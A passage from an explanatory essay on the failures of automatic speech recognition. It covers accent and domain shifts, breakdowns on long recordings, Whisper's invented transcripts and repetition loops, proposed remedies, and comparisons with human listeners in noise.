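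They explain the setbacks by looking at what developers test. The developers' own reports describe 61 evaluations on English test sets, only 12 of which covered a range of accents. If a new model gets worse at standard American English, its developers will notice before releasing it, but they may not notice if it gets worse at Vietnamese-accented English. So the list of tests a developer runs can help predict where failures will persist, even when the training data is secret. Covering more languages doesn't solve this, since Meta's multilingual systems MMS and Omnilingual had no accent-specific English test.

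Captioning services also vary widely. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested seven of them, including Zoom, YouTube and Whisper, on fairly clear recordings in standard and non-standard American accents. The worst, Google Meet, averaged a WER of 31%.

Knowing a speaker's first language can make predictions about accents more specific. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research on how the sounds of that language predict the kinds of errors a recogniser makes in English. Metzger and colleagues measured only accents, but they mention earlier findings that English recognisers did worse for children and the elderly. Trouble with children's voices was foreseeable for the same reason it was with Radio Rex.

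### Scores that did not transfer

Even ordinary telephone calls could produce far more errors than published results suggested. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) tested three leading commercial recognisers on 50 call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications. Error rates ranged from 16.5% to 19.2%, while the best published results were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome.

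Szymański and colleagues also ran the same recognisers on the benchmark itself, where they had error rates of 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard and 15.9% to 18.6% on CallHome. Each recogniser did almost as badly on CallHome's calls between friends as on the call-centre recordings, so the customers' conversations were not three times as hard as the benchmark.

Most of the difference came from how the recognisers were used. Researchers usually give a system short, pre-cut clips and a language model fitted to the same kind of conversation. The commercial products had a general language model and had to find the speech in five-minute stretches of audio. An engineer could have predicted that both changes would cause trouble. The researchers who tested the products could not name them or publish the recordings, and they gave no human error rate, so outsiders can't check how hard the calls were.

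Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, held the design constant and changed the training data. They trained the same network at Facebook on one public collection at a time, then tested it on the others. These are the error rates without a language model:

| Trained on | Audiobooks | TED talks | Wikipedia sentences | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 27.6% |
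| TED talks | 12.4% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 23.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences read by volunteers | 36.3% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Telephone calls | 14.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 6.9% |
| All of these and newspaper sentences | 2.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% |

Each network trained on a single collection did best on that collection's kind of speech, as expected. How much worse it would do on other kinds was harder to predict. Audiobooks and Wikipedia sentences are both read aloud, yet the network trained on audiobooks got 30% of words wrong on the Wikipedia sentences. The network trained on telephone calls did slightly better on TED talks than the one trained on audiobooks. A label such as "read speech" was therefore a poor guide to how well a network trained on one collection would handle another, and Likhomanenko and colleagues learned this mainly from the results.

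They also tested how well each public benchmark predicted errors on videos from social media. Scores on TED talks were the best predictor, but scores on newspaper sentences and clean audiobooks added nothing in a combined analysis. This result is tentative because it rests on only six networks. Deep Speech 2 had beaten people on both of those clean-speech tests, among others.

### Recordings longer than the training clips

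A failure at Google looked much less like anything a person would do. Narayanan, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2019), in *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models*, trained a recogniser on 56,000 hours of spoken search queries, which lasted about six seconds on average. It had an error rate of 4.9% on new queries, but other recordings gave very different results:

| Test | Average length | WER |
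|---|---|---|
| Search queries | 8 seconds | 4.9% |
| Telephone speech, cut into clips | 5 seconds | 17.5% |
| Novel read by a synthetic voice | 66 seconds | 49.0% |
| YouTube videos | 319 seconds | 69.1% |

The synthetic voice reading the novel is the most surprising case, because the audio was clean and had only one speaker. Most of the extra errors were missing words. This kind of network processes audio in small steps, and at each step it outputs either a piece of a word or a blank, which adds no text. It also carries a memory from each step to the next. During training, the engineers reset this memory after every clip, so the network never trained with memory built up over a minute. On long recordings, it often kept outputting blanks while someone was speaking.

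Someone who knew about the short clips and the reset could have predicted trouble, though not necessarily silence. But clip length was only part of the cause. The researchers trained another version on queries, distant speech, telephone calls and YouTube clips. The average clip in each of these sets was again no longer than about six seconds, yet errors on the novel fell by 90%, to roughly 5%. Simulating long recordings, for example by starting a clip with the memory left over from another one, cut errors by 67%. Combining the two remedies worked no better on the novel than varied data alone. Training on a single kind of sound had evidently left the network with a weakness that showed up on long recordings.

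On real call-centre recordings, the gains from the two remedies did add up. Varied data cut errors by 40%, and simulated length cut the remaining errors by 27%. Language Log's *AI is brittle* notes that the error rate was still 34.75% after the first remedy, which implies about 25% after both. The post's estimate for people on such material is "in the low single digits". That is probably too generous, judging by the professional transcribers' results on Switchboard and CallHome, but the machine would still be well behind.

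The network's design also mattered. Chiu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of end-to-end models for long-form speech recognition*, found that the kind of network Google had used here was much more robust on long recordings than attention-based networks, which can consult any part of the audio before writing the next piece of text. Forcing the attention to move only forwards and cutting the audio into overlapping pieces made the attention-based networks competitive, and both changes limit how much audio the network can consult at each step.

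Language Log's post argues from such cases that a learned system can do unpredictably badly on anything that differs from its training data. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues instead that neural networks usually lose accuracy gradually as the input becomes less familiar, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. The accent results for Deep Speech 2 fit Lohn's account, while the results on long recordings fit Language Log's. Which account applies seems to depend on what has changed in the input. A new accent alters sounds that the network already handles, whereas the long recordings put the network's memory into a state that never arose in training.

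### Several voices at once

Conversations with overlapping speech remained difficult for every system in these studies. Likhomanenko and colleagues tested their networks on conversations recorded by distant microphones in people's homes. The network trained on all five public collections had a word error rate of 56.9%, and extra training with noise and echoes lowered this to 51.7%. Even a leading system trained on such conversations had a word error rate of 38.6%. These figures come without a human score for comparison.

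Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, tested both people and machines on what they call an auditory Turing test. They collected 131 clips that they expected to be easy for people and hard for machines, with overlapping voices, heavy noise, distorted or reversed speech, and the audio CAPTCHAs that websites use to block bots. People solved 52% of the clips. The best model, a version of GPT-4 that accepts audio, solved nine (6.9%), and small versions of Whisper solved between one and six.

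The human figure comes from nine volunteers, who heard only 23 clips and scored from 30% to 83%. In places Noever and McKee describe human performance as near-perfect, which their own average contradicts. The advertised 917 challenges are 131 clips, each given to seven models. Two of those models solved nothing, and the summary lists 262 tests "with errors", which is twice 131, so those two models may not have run properly. Since the clips were also chosen to defeat machines, we can't use the result to estimate how often a recogniser would fail in an ordinary noisy room. People could still solve many puzzles that these models could not.

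Failure on overlapping voices was foreseeable because a standard recogniser produces a single sequence of words and cannot identify which speaker the user cares about. The second speakers in CallHome had already exposed a related assumption, that each side of a call has one voice. Noever and McKee report that their recogniser often followed the louder voice or switched between the two, and that separating the voices first made it significantly more accurate.

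Similar reasoning applies to a language the recogniser isn't set up to transcribe. Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda* takes its title from YouTube's captions for a 2018 lecture on speech recognition. The speaker gave the lecture's title in English and Turkish, and the captions rendered *konuşma tanıma*, Turkish for "speech recognition", as "canoe schemata nama". An English speaker who knew no Turkish couldn't have transcribed the phrase either, but would have noticed that it wasn't English.

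## Why do speech recognisers invent sentences nobody said?

The captions for the Turkish phrase made no sense, but they followed the sounds. Many newer recognisers also hallucinate, writing fluent text with no basis in the audio. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter" and went on, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the same clip again, the extra text was about dipping sticks in egg wash.

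### Why silence can produce a sentence

OpenAI's *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* calls Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". The decoder predicts each word fragment based on the audio and the text so far, and stops when it produces an end marker.

IBM's formula shows what such a model should do with sound that carries no information. Suppose a hiss is equally likely whatever words go with it, so that P(A|W) has the same value k for every W. Summing over all word sequences gives P(A) = k as well, and therefore

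P(W|A) = k P(W) / k = P(W)

Without information from the audio, the output depends only on which text is probable. The model will correctly write nothing if training has made an empty transcript the most probable output. OpenAI trained Whisper on some segments without speech and taught it to label them with a no-speech marker. But the probability of this marker was not enough to identify silence, so the researchers added a check on the probability the model assigned to its own words.

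Each word the decoder outputs affects which words it is likely to output next. After "Thank you for", "watching" is likely whether or not anybody is speaking. In the example above, the words about bread and butter made a recipe a likely continuation.

Recognisers based on hidden Markov models are less able to invent sentences. They match every slice of audio to part of a word, in order, so a short clip can't yield a paragraph. An encoder-decoder network doesn't have to match each slice this way, and it can keep producing text after the speech has ended.

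Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested a version called large-v3 on clips that contained no speech:

| Audio | Clips | Transcripts with words | Transcripts with any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room noise | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column includes transcripts containing only a full stop. Zolkepli also ran the model without most of OpenAI's safeguards, which some server software lacks. These choices help explain why published rates differ so much. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues also tested large-v3 in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), and it wrote something for 40.3% of their recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

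### Where the sentences come from

OpenAI trained Whisper on internet audio that came with transcripts, and the text Whisper invents resembles those transcripts. Early versions often added a plausible but almost always wrong name for the speaker, because many transcripts name the speaker while the audio seldom reveals who it is. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without speaker names.

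When a speaker retelling a fairy tale broke off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Zolkepli merged published lists of such invented phrases into a collection of 40,891 in 100 languages, including the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". Most entries had occurred only once, but a few stock phrases recur often. On real recordings without speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in the collection.

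A likely explanation is that subtitles often show these phrases over closing music, so training links them to audio without speech. OpenAI's researchers found many badly aligned transcripts in their data and removed the worst sources. Koenecke and colleagues cite a news report that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. The phrases themselves are better evidence about the cause than this report, which is weak evidence because it concerns what OpenAI did with Whisper after training it.

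### How loops arise

Some invented text repeats the same words many times. Keung, Niu and colleagues at Amazon trained an encoder-decoder network only on audiobooks, then gave it 39,323 short clips of British conversation (*Attentional Speech Recognition Models Misbehave on Out-of-domain Utterances*, 2020). No clip had more than 15 words, but for 170 of them the network wrote at least 200 characters, in one case mostly "HU HU HU". A hybrid recogniser with a hidden Markov model, trained on the same audiobooks, never did this.

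On an ordinary clip, the network's attention (the part of the audio it was using) moved steadily forward. In the example the researchers plotted, attention instead kept returning to the same stretch of sound, so the network kept rating the same word as the most probable.

A scoring rule made the loops worse. Every extra word lowers a transcript's probability, which favours short transcripts, so engineers often adjust the scores to favour longer ones. When Keung and colleagues removed this adjustment, only 11 of the 170 overlong transcripts remained, but the WER on audiobooks rose from 4.7% to 6.7%. Engineers who tuned the system on audiobooks would therefore have kept the adjustment that caused most of the loops.

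OpenAI's Whisper checks for loops by compressing its output, since repetitive text compresses well. If the text shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, Whisper transcribes the audio again with some randomness in its choice of words.

### Pauses and aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues measured hallucination in interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of speech into 13,140 clips and ran each through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in May. They then checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed. In 187 clips, or 1.4%, Whisper had invented text at least once. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were the same in both transcripts.

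The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Of all 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority, for example by sending the reader to a website. In one transcript, the recogniser followed a remark about a boy taking an umbrella with invented text about a "terror knife" and several killings.

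The rate of inventions was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. People with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of the length of their clips contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group. In a statistical model that also allowed for aphasia, age and other factors, the coefficient on this share was 0.951. Going from 15% to 41% therefore multiplies the odds of an invention by e^(0.951 × 0.26), or about 1.3, which is too small an increase for pauses to be a good predictor of which clips will contain inventions.

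*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same team, gives more direct evidence that silence is a cause. In the unedited clips they checked, the researchers confirmed 56 inventions, only three of them for the control group. They then edited some clips, for example by adding seconds of silence, and Whisper produced 85 inventions for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the control group.

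Koenecke and colleagues found no inventions when they gave the 187 clips to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. That comparison favoured the other services, because the researchers had chosen those clips because Whisper had failed on them. But Mei and colleagues ran all six services on a full set of 6,185 clips in October 2023, and again found inventions only from Whisper. OpenAI updated Whisper the following month, and in December it invented text for only 12 of the original 187 clips.

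Even a rate near 1% matters when a system is widely used. Mei and colleagues cite a report that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, had transcribed over seven million doctor visits.

### Unfamiliar speech and the word error rate

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested 20 recognisers on many kinds of speech. They had an LLM, GPT-4o mini, compare each transcript with the reference and decide whether it contained a hallucination. These are some of the results for Whisper large-v3:

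| Recordings | WER | Transcripts with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech in homes | 32.4% | 15.8% |

The word error rate (WER) was almost the same for medical consultations and court hearings, but the hallucination rate was more than three times as high in court. Longer clips could explain some of the difference, since they give more opportunities for an invention. WER can't distinguish the two cases because it counts all errors equally. For a clip with no speech, WER is undefined because the reference has no words to divide by.

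Most test sets also leave out the recordings that cause these errors. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for loops and for words written where there was no speech. The rate was 54.7% in a collection of YouTube clips with heavy background noise, and 0.41% in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos whose makers had kept only the parts with speech.

To measure how far each kind of speech was from audiobooks, Atwany and colleagues compared the average activations, h, that the two kinds produced in each of a network's L layers:

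distance = (1/L) Σ ‖mean(h in audiobooks) − mean(h in the new speech)‖²

The rise in the hallucination rate correlated strongly with distance from clean audiobooks (0.91). This doesn't quite show that hallucination increases with distance from the training data, because Whisper learned from many kinds of recording.

The definition of hallucination was also broad enough to include "What about Erasmus?" for "probably i i had asthma", which looks more like mishearing. That may be why even HuBERT, a recogniser without a text-generating decoder, had a hallucination rate of 29.5% on meetings, against Whisper's 10.1%. The idea that the decoder causes hallucinations fits only the results on celebrity interviews, where HuBERT's rate was 2.4% and Whisper's was 7.9%, although HuBERT had the higher word error rate.

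### Can engineers stop it?

The simplest remedy is to run a separate speech detector first and transcribe only the parts of the recording where it finds speech. Barański and colleagues instead compiled a "Bag of Hallucinations", a list of phrases that recognisers often invent, and deleted those phrases from the output. But people sometimes say phrases on the list, such as "thanks for watching", so this filter can delete real speech.

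Other researchers have looked for the cause inside the network. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear rule could detect hallucination from the encoder's activations. The encoder's output therefore contains information about hallucination that the decoder doesn't use properly. Adjusting features of these activations cut the hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, but slightly increased errors on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) targets individual attention heads and reports a fall in hallucination of over 80% with no loss of accuracy.

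Engineers can also retrain the model on audio without speech, as developers in Malaysia did while adapting a version of Whisper to Malay. On clips of sounds other than music, the share of transcripts with words fell from 80.7% to 9.3%. But when synthetic voices actually spoke the stock phrases, in 83 languages, the share the model recovered also fell, from 68.0% to 41.1%. Zolkepli concluded that the model had learned to write less rather than to detect speech. Some of the loss must come from specialising in Malay, which badly damaged the model's accuracy in other languages.

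Zolkepli's own experiment avoids this problem by comparing 33 pairs of retrained models that differ only in whether their training included 22,845 clips of synthetic voices speaking the stock phrases. Adding these clips improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32 pairs and reduced inventions on real recordings without speech in 31. The version Zolkepli considers best wrote words for 2.4% of the room-noise clips, down from 61.9%. It also recovered more of the spoken phrases than the original model, though the test voices came from the same synthetic source as the training voices.

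The improved model was less accurate at transcribing speech. The WER on audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and the average character error rate over 58 languages rose from about 31% to 40%. The model also still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without speech, though these were unusually hard because Zolkepli had found most of them by searching for large-v3's failures.

Newer recognisers built on LLMs have the same weakness. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on files that contained only noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR wrote text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers' own system, designed for whispered speech, did so for 4.5%, on a test set they assembled. Hallucination is therefore not specific to Whisper, and training can reduce it.

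### People fill gaps too

In an experiment published in 1970, the psychologist Richard Warren cut one speech sound out of a word in a recorded sentence and replaced it with a cough. Nearly all his listeners thought the word was complete, and they couldn't tell exactly where the cough had occurred. This effect, called phonemic restoration, shows that human listeners also fill in sounds they expect to hear, without noticing.

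But phonemic restoration repairs a short gap in otherwise clear speech, and it usually produces the right word. A listener who hears ten seconds of hiss normally knows that nobody spoke, though some people do hear speech in noise. *Novel Evidence That Attributing Affectively Salient Signal to Random Noise Is Associated with Psychosis* reports a speech illusion rate of 33.3% among patients and 8.7% among controls. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* notes that the voices such patients hear are often threatening and repetitive, like the text Whisper invents, but it calls the similarities "surface-level".

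A human transcriber who knows they have missed something can leave a gap or write "unintelligible", as the experts did in the 2020 study of racial disparities, but Whisper presents an invented sentence in the same way as the accurate one before it. Language Log's *Sleepless in Samsung?* describes a 2019 voicemail in which Google's recogniser turned a web address containing "sleepless in philly" into "www.samsung.com". A reader, Andrew Usher, commented that one would expect "[unintelligible]" rather than a wild guess.

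The WER gives developers little reason to offer that option. Let q be the probability that somebody spoke a word at a given point, and p the probability that the recogniser's best guess would then be right. Leaving a gap costs q errors on average. Writing the guess costs 1 − pq, because it is an error unless somebody spoke and the guess is right. Guessing is therefore better when

q > 1 / (1 + p)

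Let q be the chance that a word was spoken, and p the chance that the system's guess is right if one was. With p = 0.5, guessing lowers the expected word error rate (WER) whenever q is above two thirds. In test recordings cut to the parts with speech, q is close to 1, so even a poor guess lowers the expected WER. In silence q is close to zero, and a system tuned to guess will invent words.

### Did anyone predict it?

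IBM's formula implies that errors will tend towards probable text. Recognisers in Lippmann's 1997 survey made sentences out of background noise, an early sign of the form these errors would take. *Attention-Based Models for Speech Recognition* (2015), which describes an early recogniser of the newer kind, reports that the basic version failed on recordings longer than those in its training data.

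The clearest warning came from machine translation, which had adopted encoder-decoder networks before speech recognition did. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation systems on one kind of text and tested them on others. Given the German for "Look around you", a network trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." An older statistical system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which a reader can see is wrong. Koehn and Knowles warned that "hallucinated content" would mislead users.

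Two years later, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, explained the mechanism. A translation network is a language model conditioned on the source text, and nothing forces it to cover every part of that text. If the source is unlike anything in training, the network may in effect ignore it. They trained a network and an older statistical system on medical text and tested both on other subjects. The two had almost identical average scores for overlap with human translations, 11.7 and 11.8. But 35% of the network's translations were fluent and wrong, compared with 4% for the older system. (One of the researchers made these judgements, without knowing which system had produced each translation.)

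This explanation doesn't depend on translation. Anyone who applied it to speech in 2019 could have predicted fluent sentences unrelated to the audio, three years before OpenAI listed "complete hallucination" among Whisper's remaining errors and called such errors "decidedly non-human". With a list of the training sources, they might have guessed that some of these sentences would thank viewers. They could not have calculated that the rate would be about 1%, and a quick test might have led them to abandon the prediction. Keung and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Eric Battenberg and others which mentioned that silence made such a recogniser produce garbled text, but could not reproduce this when they tried digital silence and white noise on their own network in 2020.

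## Does more, and more varied, data remove the non-human failures?

Narrow training data could explain many of the failures described so far. Baidu halved its error rate on Indian accents partly by adding accented speech, and Google's recogniser stopped leaving out most of a novel once it was trained on more kinds of recording. If narrow data fully explained these failures, a recogniser trained on almost every kind of speech should fail roughly where people do. OpenAI's researchers used Whisper to test this, and other groups have since compared it with human listeners.

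### Different preparation for the same test

Researchers used to train speech recognisers mainly on recordings that people had carefully transcribed. Such transcription is expensive, so the collections were small, and one group that combined seven of them had only 5,140 hours. To train Whisper, OpenAI instead gathered 680,000 hours of internet audio that already came with transcripts of uneven quality, an approach called weak supervision. About 438,000 of those hours were English transcription, 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations.

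Many transcripts on the internet are the output of other speech recognisers, and a network trained on them would learn to imitate that output. The researchers therefore filtered out transcripts that showed signs of being machine-generated, such as a complete lack of commas. They wanted the audio to vary, but not the quality of the transcripts.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* argues that people and machines had been taking the same tests with very different preparation. A person transcribing test recordings has usually had no practice on that set, so the human score measures how well people handle out-of-distribution speech. The machine's score measures how well it handles familiar speech, because it has usually trained on hundreds of hours from the same collection. Equal scores therefore show little about how the machine would do on unfamiliar recordings.

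In 2015, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed clean audiobooks slightly better than people did, with a word error rate of 5.3%. Baidu's researchers suspected that a general-purpose system had little room to improve without adapting to that kind of speech. By 2022 the best error rate was 1.4%, but recognisers trained on audiobooks still made far more errors than people on other recordings. The system that reached 1.4% had adapted to audiobooks, so it doesn't refute Baidu's forecast. Whisper is a better counterexample because it reached 2.7% without using the training recordings from the same audiobook collection.

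### Effective robustness

OpenAI's researchers wanted to know whether Whisper did better on new recordings than its audiobook score would suggest. They used a measure from computer vision called effective robustness. For error rates, it is

effective robustness = expected WER on new data − actual WER on new data

The expected score on a new test comes from other systems, whose scores on new tests tend to follow their scores on the familiar one. A simple way to apply this is to compare two systems that have the same score on the familiar test. For this comparison, the researchers chose Meta's wav2vec 2.0, which learns first from untranscribed audio and then from transcribed audiobooks.

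| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks (the familiar test) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Speech in homes | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average of 13 test sets other than clean audiobooks | 29.3% | 12.8% |

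With wav2vec 2.0 as the baseline, Whisper's effective robustness is 16.5 percentage points. Recognisers trained on audiobooks matched a human listener on audiobooks but made about twice as many errors as the listener on other recordings, whereas the best Whisper models roughly matched the listener on both. The comparison used only one listener, so the match is approximate at best.

Wider training data is probably the main reason for Whisper's advantage, though the comparison doesn't isolate it, because Whisper's decoder is also a language model and wav2vec 2.0 ran without one. Network size matters less than one might think, since the smallest Whisper, with 39 million adjustable weights, did about as well on the other recordings as the best system trained on audiobooks. Variety isn't enough without quantity, since the model OpenAI trained on half a percent of the data did far worse, presumably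 with much the same mix of sources.

Whisper's word error rate of 13.8% on Switchboard is also far above the 5.1% that Microsoft's system reached in 2017. Some of the difference comes from formatting, because Whisper never learned Switchboard's transcription conventions. But a system fitted to one kind of speech can still beat a broadly trained one on that kind.

### Listening in noise

Noise gave people a large advantage in Lippmann's and Meyer's comparisons, but more recent results are very different.

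Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native speakers of British English, wav2vec 2.0 and two sizes of Whisper. The recordings had either a steady hiss with the spectrum of speech or pub noise in the background, and in some of them the speaker wore a cotton face mask. People did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the small Whisper. The large Whisper did better than people in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well. Words in the sentences were hard to guess from the words before them, so the large Whisper can't have done better simply by predicting text.

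The winning version had trained on over 500 years of speech, according to the University of Zurich news item *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. That is more than 4 million hours, within the range Moore estimated from his broadcast-news figures. Chodroff points out that people match this performance after "just a handful of years".

A German experiment shows that a score on clean speech reveals little about performance in noise. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 people type out recordings, averaging 11 seconds each, of loosely connected sentences. In the noisy versions, the speech ranged from slightly quieter than the noise to ten times as powerful. They also ran the noisy recordings through five noise-removal programs. They reported accuracy, which the table converts to word error rates.

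| | Clean | Noisy | After noise removal (five programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.9% | 14.4% | 18.8–31.0% |
| QuartzNet | 5.4% | 41.8% | 27.3–40.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.9% | 29.8% | 18.9–31.5% |
| Parakeet | 3.0% | 5.0% | 10.2–26.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 1.9% | 5.9% | 8.6–22.1% |

On clean speech, people and all four machines are within four percentage points of one another. In noise, QuartzNet makes almost three times as many errors as people, while Parakeet, which NVIDIA trained on about 120,000 hours of English, makes about a third as many.

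The last column shows another change, in how the machines responded to noise removal. It made every recording set harder for people, probably because the programs leave unfamiliar distortions in the speech. QuartzNet improved with all five programs and wav2vec 2.0 with four, but the broadly trained machines, Parakeet and Whisper, got worse, as people did. Their accuracy on individual recordings also correlated more strongly with human accuracy (0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for the other two). Parakeet and Whisper also learn which words tend to follow which, so their training data may not be the only reason they behave more like people.

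But these averages treat any error rate above 100% as 100%. De Oliveira and colleagues needed this limit because Whisper sometimes repeated one phrase hundreds of times. A listener may give up on a noisy recording, but would not do that. In the worst case, Whisper's accuracy was −2,061%, or almost 22 errors for every word spoken. Without the limit, the correlation between people and one small version of Whisper fell from 0.82 to 0.32.

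### Hearing tests for machines

Some researchers have used tests designed to diagnose hearing loss. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern recognisers as normal to mildly impaired compared with human listeners. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, reached a similar result for the largest Whisper model on unpredictable American English sentences. Like Meyer, they measured the speech level at which the model got half the words right.

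German speech raised Whisper's threshold by 4.9 dB. In echoing rooms, where the test was also in German, Whisper needed the speech to be at least 5.9 dB louder than people did. If the penalty for German is the same in those rooms, the echoes may account for only about 1 dB of that gap. Whisper trained on much less German than English, so a lack of German training data may explain most of the gap.

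"Human level" also depends on the listeners. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested Whisper and human listeners on Arabic sentences mixed with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Whisper did not differ significantly from 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing. When the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, Whisper got 45% of words wrong and the sighted listeners 40%, but ten blind listeners got 15% wrong. The exact rates are doubtful because the study's figures for questions and commands don't agree with these totals.

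The machine still makes different errors from people when their scores match. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, found that Whisper transcribed non-native speakers at least as accurately as human listeners did, but its transcripts differed substantially from the listeners' responses, especially in louder noise. In the British experiment, people who missed something tended to write a fragment of a sentence, while wav2vec 2.0 often wrote gibberish and Whisper wrote complete, grammatical sentences that could be entirely wrong. Similar tendencies appeared in Microsoft's parity test, where people left words out and the machine filled them in.

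Overlapping voices are harder to assess. Noever and McKee reported that machine transcripts were largely unintelligible when people talked over one another. But *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks* (2025) compared LLMs that take audio as input with 40 people on questions about mixtures of voices, and the larger models were significantly better than people at picking up information from two or three speakers at once. Answering such questions is a different task from transcribing one chosen voice, and people normally follow one speaker by ignoring the others. Machines may therefore still be less reliable than people at picking out one voice, even when they understand more of the mixture.

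### Chopped and rearranged speech

Matching scores on noisy speech don't show that people and machines use the same information in the sound. Hearing researchers have distorted speech in precise ways to study which information people use. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) applied these distortions to four recognisers, including wav2vec 2.0, in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*.

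Many of the machines' results resembled those of people. People understand a recording almost perfectly when it is cut into pieces of up to 50 milliseconds and each piece is played backwards, but they struggle when the pieces are longer than 100 milliseconds. The machines showed much the same limits. Like people, they coped better with slowed speech than with sped-up speech, and they failed at about the same point when the researchers scrambled the sound within each piece. Adolfi and colleagues warn against inferring too much from these similarities. If the information in speech is concentrated at certain timescales, destroying it there will hurt any system that uses it, however that system works internally.

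The four machines' results differed when bursts of noise or silence replaced parts of the speech, and wav2vec 2.0 behaved most like people. All four failed on "repackaged" speech, which researchers make by cutting speech into short pieces, speeding each one up and adding silence after it. For example, a 250-millisecond piece might become 83 milliseconds of speech and 167 milliseconds of silence, which keeps the sentence at its original length. People find such fast speech very hard to follow without the silences and much easier with them, but the machines only got worse as the silences grew longer.

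One explanation is that the brain processes speech in a rhythm and the pauses give it time to catch up. Another is that the pauses restore the large-scale rises and falls in loudness that listeners use as landmarks. Either way, Adolfi and colleagues predicted that engineers would need to change the design, because neither new training methods nor larger networks would fix the failure. No one seems to have published a test of this on recognisers trained as broadly as Whisper. All four systems had learned to transcribe from audiobooks, so narrow data could still be part of the cause.

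Few users will need a transcript of repackaged or locally reversed speech, but other distortions in the study have everyday equivalents. People play podcasts at double speed, internet calls drop short stretches of sound, and a slamming door can mask part of a word.

Ordinary variation in timing also affects people and machines differently. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) describes a method that changes the speed of parts of a sentence to help second-language listeners tell similar words apart. The method barely helped Whisper. Slowing the whole sentence helped it most, reducing its error rate on the critical words from 21.4% to 16.4%, though that effect was only just statistically significant. The difference could come from Whisper's design or from its training.

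Broader training doesn't make every part of a network more human-like. *Under the hood* masked single speech sounds with noise or silence, much as Warren had done with a cough, and looked for traces of the missing sound in each network's encoder. Wav2vec 2.0 restored the sounds better than Whisper large-v3, although wav2vec's training was much narrower. Whisper may restore more of them in its decoder, which the study did not examine.

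### Sounds that only a network recognises

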